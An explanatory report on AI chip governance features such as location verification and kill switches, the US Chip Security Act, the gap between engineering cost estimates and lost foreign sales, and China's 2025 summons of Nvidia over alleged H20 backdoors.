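# Market-access and trust costs of AI chip governance features

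## How chip governance features work and where US law stands

A chip governance feature lets an outside party verify or limit where or how the owner of a computer chip uses it. The feature can be built into the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) or its management software. Governments and researchers have proposed such features for the chips that train and run AI systems, chiefly so that the United States can tell whether chips it allows abroad have ended up in China. Published estimates of what the features would cost mostly count engineering work, servers and chip area, and tend to leave out lost sales. A market-access cost is the profit lost when a foreign government excludes a product, or discourages its purchase, because of the feature. A trust cost is the loss when customers who are free to buy the product refuse, delay or demand a discount because they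 distrust the feature. How large either cost could be depends on what a given feature lets an outsider do and what the law would require.

### AI chips and the controls on them

AI chips are processors that do a very large number of simple calculations at once, and training and running an AI model consists mostly of such calculations. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games, and the American company Nvidia is the leading seller. The biggest buyers are cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which use some of the computing power themselves and rent out the rest. Other buyers include AI developers, governments and neoclouds, which are cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

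The United States controls exports of the most advanced AI chips because it fears they would strengthen China's armed forces and speed up Chinese AI development. According to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, and the law gives them no presumption of approval. Nvidia may not sell its Blackwell generation to China, while Washington still considers sales of the older H200 case by case.

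Smugglers have found ways around the licences. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, on the usual route. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 at a time. The *Financial Times* traced about $1 billion of Nvidia chips that reached China in three months of 2025. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that favours tighter controls, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwells. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers are getting computers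 with Nvidia chips into China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has few people to track shipments through several countries and a chain of short-lived companies, so getting evidence of a chip's location from the chip itself is appealing.

### Timing a signed reply

Location verification checks whether a chip is in or near the place where its owner is authorised to use it, usually at the level of a country. Satellite positioning works poorly for this because GPS signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. Researchers favour delay-based location verification, which relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

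1. The manufacturer places a secret key inside each chip and publishes or keeps a matching public key, with which others can check the chip's signatures.
2. A landmark server, meaning a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature proves which chip replied, and the random number proves that nobody prepared the reply in advance.
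5. The server turns the delay into a distance. The signal had to go out and come back, so the chip can be no further away than the signal's speed multiplied by half the delay.

Engineers call the signed reply an attestation: a cryptographically signed statement by a chip that proves its identity or the state of its software.

Suppose Nvidia has sold a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and the landmark server is in Singapore, about 300 km away. The reply arrives after 8 milliseconds. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 300 × 8 ÷ 2 = 1,200 km from Singapore. The nearest part of China's Hainan island is almost 2,000 km away. A reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds in a straight line through empty space, and about 20 through optical fibre, where light travels roughly 200 km per millisecond. The chip is therefore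 not in China. It could still be in Jakarta, which is also within 1,200 km of Singapore, so telling Malaysia from Indonesia would require more servers in other places.

A slow reply proves much less. If the answer takes 25 milliseconds, the chip may be in Hainan, or it may be in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested network. Congestion can only add time, so the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. The method is hard to cheat because a smuggler can make a chip look further away than it is but not closer, unless they extract its secret key and install it on another machine near the server. The check is therefore only as good as the chip's protection of its key. An operator could also pass the test and ship the chip the next day, so the server has to keep testing the chip over time.

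Precision depends on how near the server is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location can be verified to within about 20 miles at best. A signal travels 20 miles and back over fibre in a third of a millisecond, so achieving that precision leaves almost no room for network delay. For export control, a circle of several hundred miles is often enough.

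Most of the parts exist. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips using servers rented from Google's cloud. It also cites James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who found in Nvidia's documentation that the processors already contain the necessary key. The main things still needed are a firmware update, which would cost under a million dollars by one estimate, and a network of landmark servers.

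No location check can detect a Chinese company renting a chip that never left Malaysia. The Commerce Department dealt with such rentals separately. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres need a US licence to supply China-headquartered firms with computing power above a set threshold (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*).

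### Four degrees of outside control

The location check is the mildest of the features that researchers and governments have discussed. The table lists it with three others, ordered by how much control each gives to someone other than the chip's owner, from least to most.

| Feature | What an outsider learns | What the outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | That a particular chip was within a certain distance of a server at a certain moment | Ask questions or open an investigation; the chip works as before |
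| Continuous telemetry | A running record of the chip's condition, which can include its load, its software and its network delay | Notice chips that move, go silent or behave oddly; the chip works as before |
| Licence to run | That the chip has asked for a renewal, plus whatever else the issuer demands as a condition | Refuse the renewal, after which the chip slows down or stops |
| Kill switch | Nothing, necessarily | Disable the chip remotely at any moment |

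Telemetry is already in commercial use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring tool, but it has given no start date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) presents the requirement as part of a wider push on export compliance. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server readings and communication delay to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). A neocloud that runs such software discloses more than one that answers an occasional ping, since a record of load over time can show when it is busy and perhaps roughly how much business it has. Nvidia cannot use the software to stop the chips.

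With a licence to run, the chip's firmware checks for a signed permission with an expiry date, and the owner must obtain a new one before the old one lapses. The issuer can attach conditions, such as a passed location check. The ranking of the last two features, the licence and the kill switch, is less obvious than the table suggests. An owner can defeat a simple kill switch by disconnecting the chip from the network so that the command never arrives, but a disconnected chip that needs a licence will stop when its permission expires. The licence does at least guarantee use until a known date, which a kill switch does not, and this difference matters most to owners such as hospitals and defence ministries.

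A chip with geofencing checks its own location and stops working outside a permitted area. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device without its owner's consent. Any of the four features would be a backdoor if the manufacturer installed it secretly.

A location check is technically very different from a kill switch, but the difference matters less to a suspicious buyer. The buyer cannot easily inspect the firmware, and a manufacturer that can add a location check through an update can add something else the same way. Chinese regulators voiced this kind of suspicion when they summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

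### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main US proposal is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate in May 2025, and eight members of both parties then introduced it in the House, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The May version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export.

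Later versions are looser. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered on 28 June 2026, would add the text to the House's annual defence bill. The Secretary of Commerce would begin an assessment, including a cost analysis, on the day of enactment and report to Congress within 210 days. Proposed regulations would follow within 270 days and a final rule within one year. From then on, any covered chip that goes abroad, or changes hands there, would need a "chip security mechanism" able to show whether someone has illegally diverted it. The requirement would cover data-centre chips but not those inside the United States.

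The Secretary could accept any of these mechanisms, or a combination:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic attestations by a company that all its chips are accounted for;
- location checks by ping from a landmark server, through software or firmware;
- any other method that demonstrates "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

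"Attestation" here means a company's formal declaration, not a cryptographic proof. The company must have its headquarters in the United States, belong to a company that does, or satisfy the Secretary that it is reliable. A US company must also certify that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could probably meet these requirements. A Malaysian neocloud would find it harder and might face inspections or pings instead. The text expressly lets the Secretary vary the mechanism by region and by party.

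The Act could take effect without creating any new chip governance feature, because audits and company declarations put nothing into the chip. The Commerce Department will decide whether it does, and any estimate of cost depends heavily on that decision. One argument for pings is that they may be more effective than inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and that an operator with notice of a visit can move things around before the auditors arrive.

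Huizenga's text also limits the mandate. Nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. But the clause does not forbid the Commerce Department to seek such features under other powers, and a neighbouring line preserves the Secretary's other enforcement authority. The bill's history could also give foreign buyers a reason for doubt. A July 2025 U.S. House draft contains wording, absent from the June 2026 text, about studying ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips.

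Two other powers could affect how foreign customers react. The Secretary may keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. The Secretary must also assess each year how competitive foreign chips are, and may waive the requirements only after finding that they place an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export-control powers have not solved the problem. Congress would receive 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The drafters therefore foresaw that American firms might lose business because of the mandate, but they set strict conditions for a waiver.

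CBO's cost estimate for the bill hardly addresses that possibility. CBO does not count new licence conditions, including chip security mechanisms, as a mandate on the private sector, because exporters have no entitlement to a licence. Its estimate of mandate costs therefore excludes both the cost of building the mechanisms and lost foreign sales.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*), despite objections from the semiconductor industry's trade association. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By November they were helped by a scandal over Huang's alleged relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Reuters' *China's access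 to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson on a growing consensus for limits after the allegations.

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle within Congress's leadership until he endorsed the measures on 3 December. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three bills: the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. While such a ban lasts, Nvidia has no legal Blackwell sales in China for a tracking feature to reduce.

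The Chip Security Act was not yet law as of 4 December 2026. Congressional leaders expected to release the text of the defence package within days, and it may differ from the June version in its deadline, list of mechanisms or kill-switch clause.

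## What engineering estimates count and what they omit

The Trump administration recommended in July 2025 that the government explore location verification, but did not specify what it would cost. The bills then before Congress included no cost estimate either, according to TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025). Most published cost figures come from think tanks and journalists.

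### Two prices for a location check

The main estimate comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, published in April 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonprofit research group. They concluded that a delay-based scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They thought it would need several dozen landmark servers at most. In calculations they called "extremely tentative", they estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Forty such servers would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years. That is consistent with the $1 million estimate, but the upper figure leaves only $100,000 for writing and testing the software.

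Transformer credits IAPS with a much larger estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. A firmware update would add less than $1 million, and the work might take as little as six months. Brass and Aarne meant the $1 million to cover the whole scheme, including servers, but Transformer applies it to the update alone. Over three years, Transformer's servers would cost $7.5 million to $37.5 million, at least seven times the original total.

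Much of the gap probably comes from how precisely the check has to locate a chip. Brass and Aarne mainly wanted to show that a chip is not in China or another restricted country. For that, several servers would be enough for North America and several more for western Europe. Only East Asia, eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need dense coverage, with perhaps one server for each big city. Confirming that a chip is in a particular permitted country takes more servers. An unsigned follow-up to the IAPS report, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites one study that located machines in Europe to within 100 km with 80 servers, and another that used 450 for similar precision in the United States. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) puts the number for good accuracy worldwide at under 500. The US government may need about ten times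 as many servers to detect that a chip has moved from Malaysia to Indonesia as it would to detect only a move to China.

The price per server is harder to reconcile, because $25,000 a year is almost four times the top of IAPS's range and Transformer gives no breakdown. AI Frontiers and the follow-up both suggest renting machines from cloud companies, which would at least avoid the cost of buying and installing them.

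The software seems to be the easy part. A small team of generalist engineers built a working prototype for Nvidia's H100 in a few weeks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025). A product that has to run reliably in data centres around the world needs far more testing than a prototype, but James Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not expect it to be much work for Nvidia. Nvidia has since done some of that work, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. The money it has already spent is not a cost of the Chip Security Act, so the extra engineering the Act would require should cost less than an estimate that assumes Nvidia is starting from scratch.

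The estimates cover customers' costs less completely. The follow-up explains that firewalls normally block the pings, so chip owners would have to reconfigure their networks. Most AI chips cannot run the whole exchange themselves and would need an ordinary processor in the same machine to relay the messages. The follow-up recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before acting on them, to avoid false alarms from slow connections. A data centre near a restricted border might also need a secure satellite antenna. None of this looks expensive for a large cloud company, but the follow-up gives no dollar figures, and a small neocloud has fewer engineers to do the work.

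### What CBO priced

The only official estimate of the bill's cost comes from CBO, and its main figure is for staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security. CBO expects the bureau to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year, for a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress.

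CBO also found that the bill imposes a mandate on some private companies, and that complying would cost them less than $214 million a year. The $214 million figure is the threshold in the federal law on mandates, not CBO's estimate of the cost to industry. The mandate applies only to companies that need no licence but would have to answer the Commerce Department's requests for information, and CBO thinks they would have that information readily available.

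CBO also expects the bureau to deny more export licences if the bill passes. Each denial is a lost sale for the exporter unless somebody else buys the chips. But CBO estimates effects on the federal budget, so the only effect of the denials it counts is the fines that some exporters might later pay, which it expects to be negligible.

The Commerce Department's own assessment could go further. An August 2025 draft of the bill from the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required an estimate of the cost of defeating the security mechanisms at scale. The estimate would be useful because a check that smugglers can evade cheaply is poor value however little it costs to build. A few months earlier, IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) had made a similar request, urging the government to commission a feasibility study of delay-based location verification.

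### Features that need new hardware

The low figures assume that the chip already contains the security hardware the check relies on. They do not apply to features with more control over the chip. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, also wanted to prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence, and Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* noted that this would be more technologically complex than checking their location.

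How much complexity a governance feature adds to a chip depends on how secure the feature has to be. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes two versions of an off-switch. The first, which its authors had proposed earlier, is a firmware off-switch that uses security hardware already on the chip. They regard it as the fastest to deploy but possibly vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point. Their newer design would put thousands of small security blocks into future chips, and each block would independently check whether the chip has permission to run.

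The second version changes both the kind and the size of the cost. A company can write a firmware update once and install it on a million chips for little more than the price of installing it on one. Extra circuits take up space on every chip, so the maker pays for them with each unit. The maker also has to wait for a new generation of chips to add them. According to Transformer, a major change in chip architecture usually takes two to three years.

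Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are more ambitious still. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding the mechanisms to AI chips as a tool of international governance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a version in which a separate processor on the device would make verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. Two countries could use such claims to check that each is keeping an agreement on AI. A buyer would be accepting much more than an occasional ping, so neither the engineering cost nor the customer's likely reaction can be inferred from those for a location check.

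Researchers treat the cost as an open question. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists cost, operational impact and lead time among the matters that need more work. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne said that much of the technology more or less exists, but that engineers still have to develop protocols and agree on precise standards. Until they do, cost estimates cannot be based on a fixed design.

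### Sales that writers mention but do not price

Writers on chip governance often mention foreign sales, and more of them expect a gain than a loss. Broad export controls already cost American firms business, and *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), presents this as a reason to develop on-chip mechanisms. If these mechanisms could verify where chips were, the government could restrict fewer countries. A later CNAS paper (2024) makes the same argument and adds that narrower restrictions would give foreign companies less reason to remove American parts from their supply chains. Researchers at RAND, another think tank, seem to have had the same hope. The subtitle of their *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, 2024), cited in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security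 Priority* (2025), gives the aim as finding technical solutions to "exempt" chips from two categories of export control.

IAPS's 2025 submission mentions the Middle East as a possible customer, and AI Frontiers also mentions possible customers among "swing states" on good terms with both Washington and Beijing.

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, gives enough figures to calculate one such gain. Under the rules of early 2025, a company in a partly restricted country could import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence. Burga values these at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. He proposed cutting the limit to 200 chips in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, unless the chips had approved security features. For each buyer there that wanted the full 1,700, the features would then allow the sale of another 1,500 chips a year, worth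 $37.5 million.

But the sellers would be no better off than before, because the existing rules already allowed all 1,700 chips without any special features. The gain appears only when measured against Burga's own stricter limit. The same caution applies to the other promised gains. Location checks bring in new sales only if the government would otherwise have refused them and then relaxes its rules.

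Fewer writers mention losses. Transformer reports the argument that a tracking mandate could drive foreign governments from American technology to suppliers such as Huawei, though Transformer considered Huawei far behind in quality and scale at the time. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, asks whether the bill's measures would preserve or erode global trust in American technology.

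Some of the bill's supporters discuss neither cost nor distrust. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) explains in detail how servers can locate a chip and predicts that secure exports will bring prosperity, but it includes no prices. GeoComply sells location technology, so it has a commercial interest. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) also bases its case on technical feasibility and the protection of users' privacy.

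The table compares the sources on location checks and the bill.

| Source | Priced | Named but not priced | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS, 2024 report | Whole scheme, under $1 million for several years | Easier trade if broad bans become unnecessary | Lost sales, from the $1 million figure |
| Transformer | Firmware, under $1 million; servers, $2.5–12.5 million a year | Foreign customers' distrust | Customers' own technical work; new sales |
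| CBO | Federal staff, $12 million over 2026–2031 | More licence denials | Cost of building the mechanisms; lost foreign sales |
| *Location Verification for AI Chips*, unsigned follow-up | Nothing | Servers; customers' network changes; false alarms | Lost or new sales |
| AI Frontiers | Nothing | Firmware; servers; sales to "swing states" | Sales lost through distrust of the check |
| CNAS, 2025 section on location checks | Nothing | Firmware; servers; savings on inspections | Foreign buyers' distrust |
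| Foundation for American Innovation | Nothing | Engineers' time; wider exports | Sales lost through distrust |
| ASF and GeoComply | Nothing | Secure exports | Buyers' distrust |
| Dorsey | Nothing | Nothing | Lost sales |

### Why the studies stop at engineering

Most of these authors wanted to find out whether a location check would work. In 2024 many people in Washington did not know that such a check was possible without new hardware, and Brass and Aarne described their report as an initial introduction. They also recommended that companies experiment first on chips with a particularly high risk of diversion. How every foreign customer would react to a legal mandate was not yet a pressing question.

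The question is also hard for an outsider to answer, because Nvidia and its customers don't disclose who was about to order chips, at what price, or why some of them changed their minds. Published sales figures can also mislead. CNAS points out in its 2025 paper that Singapore appeared in Nvidia's accounts as a large source of revenue because customers handled their billing there, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of the company's revenue. An estimate of the cost of a Singaporean boycott based on the billing figures would be far too high.

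Political changes can make a forecast of foreign reactions outdated even if it uses the best sales data, and a forecast based on the mood of 2025 would already need revising. That year, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that Washington might not care about restricting China's access to chips for much longer. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on selling H200s to China, but that same month a House committee approved a bill that would let Congress block chip sales to countries of concern, as ASF and GeoComply recount.

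There are good reasons to leave out forecasts of lost orders. Nobody outside the industry can check them the way other engineers can check the price of a server, yet they look just as reliable in a table beside server costs. Chipmakers are best placed to supply the forecasts, but they have an interest in high ones. An engineering estimate is also a sensible first step. If a location check cost $10 billion to build, there would be little point in asking whether customers minded it. Leaving the forecasts out is defensible as long as readers remember what the figure covers. IAPS made that clear by giving the cost "to set up and maintain" the scheme.

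### When the engineering figure stands for the whole cost

Forgetting this limit can lead to a large error. Suppose Nvidia makes a profit of $15,000 on an H100 that sells for $30,000. CNAS uses that price in its 2025 paper, and the profit is an assumption. The most expensive server network in Transformer's range costs $12.5 million a year, which is the profit on 833 chips. If a foreign customer cancelled an order for 10,000 chips because of the location check and nobody else wanted them, Nvidia would lose $150 million in profit, or the cost of 12 years of servers. Customers could also reduce Nvidia's profit by negotiating discounts. A 1% discount on $1.25 billion of sales would cost Nvidia $12.5 million, as much as one year of servers.

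The cancelled order might instead cost almost nothing. CNAS argues that American demand is strong enough for Nvidia to redirect sales from risky buyers in Asia to customers at home. CNAS was discussing stricter checks on customers, but the same reasoning would apply to chips that a foreign buyer refused because of a tracking feature. The engineering estimate can also be too high, because the feature might make new sales possible. If location checks led Washington to allow 833 more chips a year to go to countries it now restricts, the extra profit would pay for the servers. The estimate is the same in all these cases, so it cannot show whether the feature would be good for business or seriously harm it.

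This omission can also lead to the wrong choice of mechanism. CNAS calls location verification more cost-effective than post-shipment checks that rely on people visiting data centres, which is very likely true of labour costs. The latest text of the Chip Security Act would allow either. But some customers may prefer an inspector who visits twice a year to firmware that responds to an American server, and for them inspections could be cheaper overall.

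Finally, a low engineering estimate affects how people judge the companies that object, because it would be hard to think of an innocent reason to resist if a firmware update were the only expense. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the check low-cost and wonders whether Nvidia and others oppose such measures because "they are afraid of what we'll find". A company might also object because it expects to lose foreign customers, and the price of the update is not evidence for either motive.

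## China's 2025 summons of Nvidia and what its regulators did next

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The US government had blocked H20 sales in April and allowed them again in mid-July, about two weeks before the summons. Over the following months Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 and then restricted other Nvidia chips. The episode is the main example of a government complaining about a tracking proposal and then keeping the product out, although how far the complaint explains the exclusion is uncertain.

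### What the regulator alleged

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the CAC's brief statement in full. The regulator said that "serious security issues" in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. It added that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to include "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. It required Nvidia to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 and submit supporting documents.

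The CAC did not claim that the H20 contains a tracker or a kill switch. Calling these technologies mature does not mean that they are in the H20. But the CAC's demand for an explanation presupposed that the backdoors existed, as did some news reports. Caixin Global's *CX Briefing* (2025), for example, described the tracking and shutdown technologies as built into the chip.

The regulator named neither the bill nor the experts, but it is easy to infer that the bill was the Chip Security Act. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) called the passage an "apparent reference" to the Act, and state broadcaster CGTN's *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025) mentioned Senator Cotton's version alongside the summons. Research firm Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor”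 concerns* (2025) pointed instead to Representative Foster's proposal. The difference matters because Foster also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, which is much closer to "remote shutdown" than a location check is.

The CAC published no test results and described no specific flaw. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the English report from the official news agency Xinhua, added no technical detail. Chinese commentators mostly discussed what was possible, and two of their arguments apply to almost any foreign chip. Asia Times quotes the technology columnist Wang Xinxi, who thought Nvidia "may have already added" location tracking because its chips contain encrypted areas that could hold a backdoor. Another writer, citing the chairman of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, warned that someone could insert malicious code while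 a chip was being made, packaged or tested, and that users would struggle to find it.

The tracking claim had some basis, because engineers have demonstrated a location check on the H100, which shares its Hopper design with the H20. But that check needs the owner's cooperation, so it is hardly a backdoor. The remote shutdown claim had no comparable public support.

Nvidia replied the same day that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", Tang (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. This directly answered the allegation about shutdown but left open whether a chip could help reveal its location, which is neither access nor control in the ordinary sense.

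Chinascope cites Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who complained that Nvidia had offered no technical evidence to support its denial and suggested audits, code reviews or outside verification. Nvidia would find it hard to clear itself this way, because an audit that found no backdoor could not rule out a well-hidden one. Giving Chinese officials access to Nvidia's firmware would probably also alarm Washington.

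### What a summons can lead to

The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Geopolitechs identifies an article in each (56, 44 and 64) that lets officials summon a company when they find a significant security risk. Under the first two, the company must then take steps to remove the risk. The third also lets officials order a compliance audit. These provisions deal mainly with companies that run networks or process data, so they fit a chip seller rather awkwardly.

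A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Regulators can fine a company if it refuses to correct a security defect or if the defect causes harm, but Geopolitechs puts the maximum fine at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. Asia Times reports that Nvidia had just ordered 300,000 H20s worth about $3.6 billion from its manufacturer, TSMC, or $12,000 per chip, so the largest fine would have equaled the value of about six chips.

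A summons does not always lead to anything further. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) gives the example of Walmart, which Chinese authorities summoned in March 2025 without taking further action. Experts cited in TMTPost's *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips* also saw the meeting with Nvidia as early supervision rather than a formal investigation.

The more serious procedure is a cybersecurity review, which can involve thirteen ministries and needs approval from the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a high-level party body. If a product fails, operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, can no longer buy it. This happened to the American memory-chip maker Micron in 2023. Chinese officials did not use the term "cybersecurity review" when they summoned Nvidia, but Geopolitechs said a review was likely if Washington kept pushing location verification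 and Nvidia failed to convince the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

### Commentary, then guidance against buying

Public pressure began the next day, 1 August, when *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" It called for "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. Nvidia repeated its denial and later published a longer one on its blog.

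On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, called the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment, and told readers they could choose not to buy it (Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025)). The account also mentioned the May 2025 tracking bill, according to Tech Edition (2025). Its complaints that the chip was outdated and bad for the environment did not depend on whether the chip could be tracked.

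Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20. The notices were especially firm about government and national security work by state enterprises or private companies. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the notices had gone out "over the past few weeks", so some could have preceded the summons. The notices and the summons may have been parts of the same policy, rather than one causing the other.

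The emphasis on government and security work is consistent with a real fear of remote shutdown, because a disabled chip could do the most damage there. A simpler possible explanation is that Beijing can tell state bodies what to buy more easily than it can tell private companies, whatever its reason for wanting them to buy Chinese chips.

Guidance of this kind can be harder for an exporter to deal with than a ban. A published ban identifies the products and buyers it covers, so a company can look for ways to comply. Nvidia had no published rule against the H20 to point to and no stated technical standard to meet. An estimate of market-access costs that counts only formal bans would omit the H20.

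The effect on orders was hard to predict, even for people who followed Chinese regulation closely. Chen, who advised clients of the consultancy The Asia Group, read the summons as a political signal to a domestic audience and expected H20 sales to remain strong. But in November 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that large H20 orders had never materialised, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. She did not attribute the shortfall to the security allegations. Customers never placed many of these orders, which makes them harder to count than cancellations.

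### Later limits on other Nvidia chips

The clearest report of an official instruction to stop purchases concerns a different chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had also designed to comply with US export rules. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC, the regulator that had summoned Nvidia, had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the chip, and that companies which had begun testing then told their suppliers to stop work. But according to the newspaper, officials had concluded that Chinese processors were now as good as those the US allowed Nvidia to sell in China, which is a reason to favour domestic suppliers even if Nvidia's chips are secure.

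Beijing also had ways to pressure Nvidia that were unrelated to tracking. China's market regulator had opened an antitrust investigation into the company in December 2024, several months before the Chip Security Act was introduced. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful Hopper chip. In late January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of purchases by large Chinese internet companies. Approving the stronger chip six months after the summons would have been odd if officials had been convinced that Hopper chips contained a kill switch.

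The approval did not lead to large deliveries. Each purchase also needed permission from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. In mid-July a US trade official told Congress that only a very small number of chips had shipped. ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each by August, although US licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000. Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong, which lacks enough electricity to run them.

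Sending the chips to Hong Kong makes more sense as a way to reserve mainland data centres for Chinese processors than as a defence against a kill switch, which would work just as well there. Reports on the limits in 2026 support that reading. In July officials told companies that they could buy some H200s to train AI models but should favour Chinese chips for running them, according to a report in The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and the reason given was Beijing's reluctance to depend more on American technology.

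Worries about dependence and backdoors partly overlap. In April 2025, Washington showed that it could cut off new H20s without any special feature in the chip. A kill switch would also let it disable the chips China already had. A Chinese official who feared a supply cutoff had good reason to fear a kill switch too, and could limit imports without deciding which was more likely.

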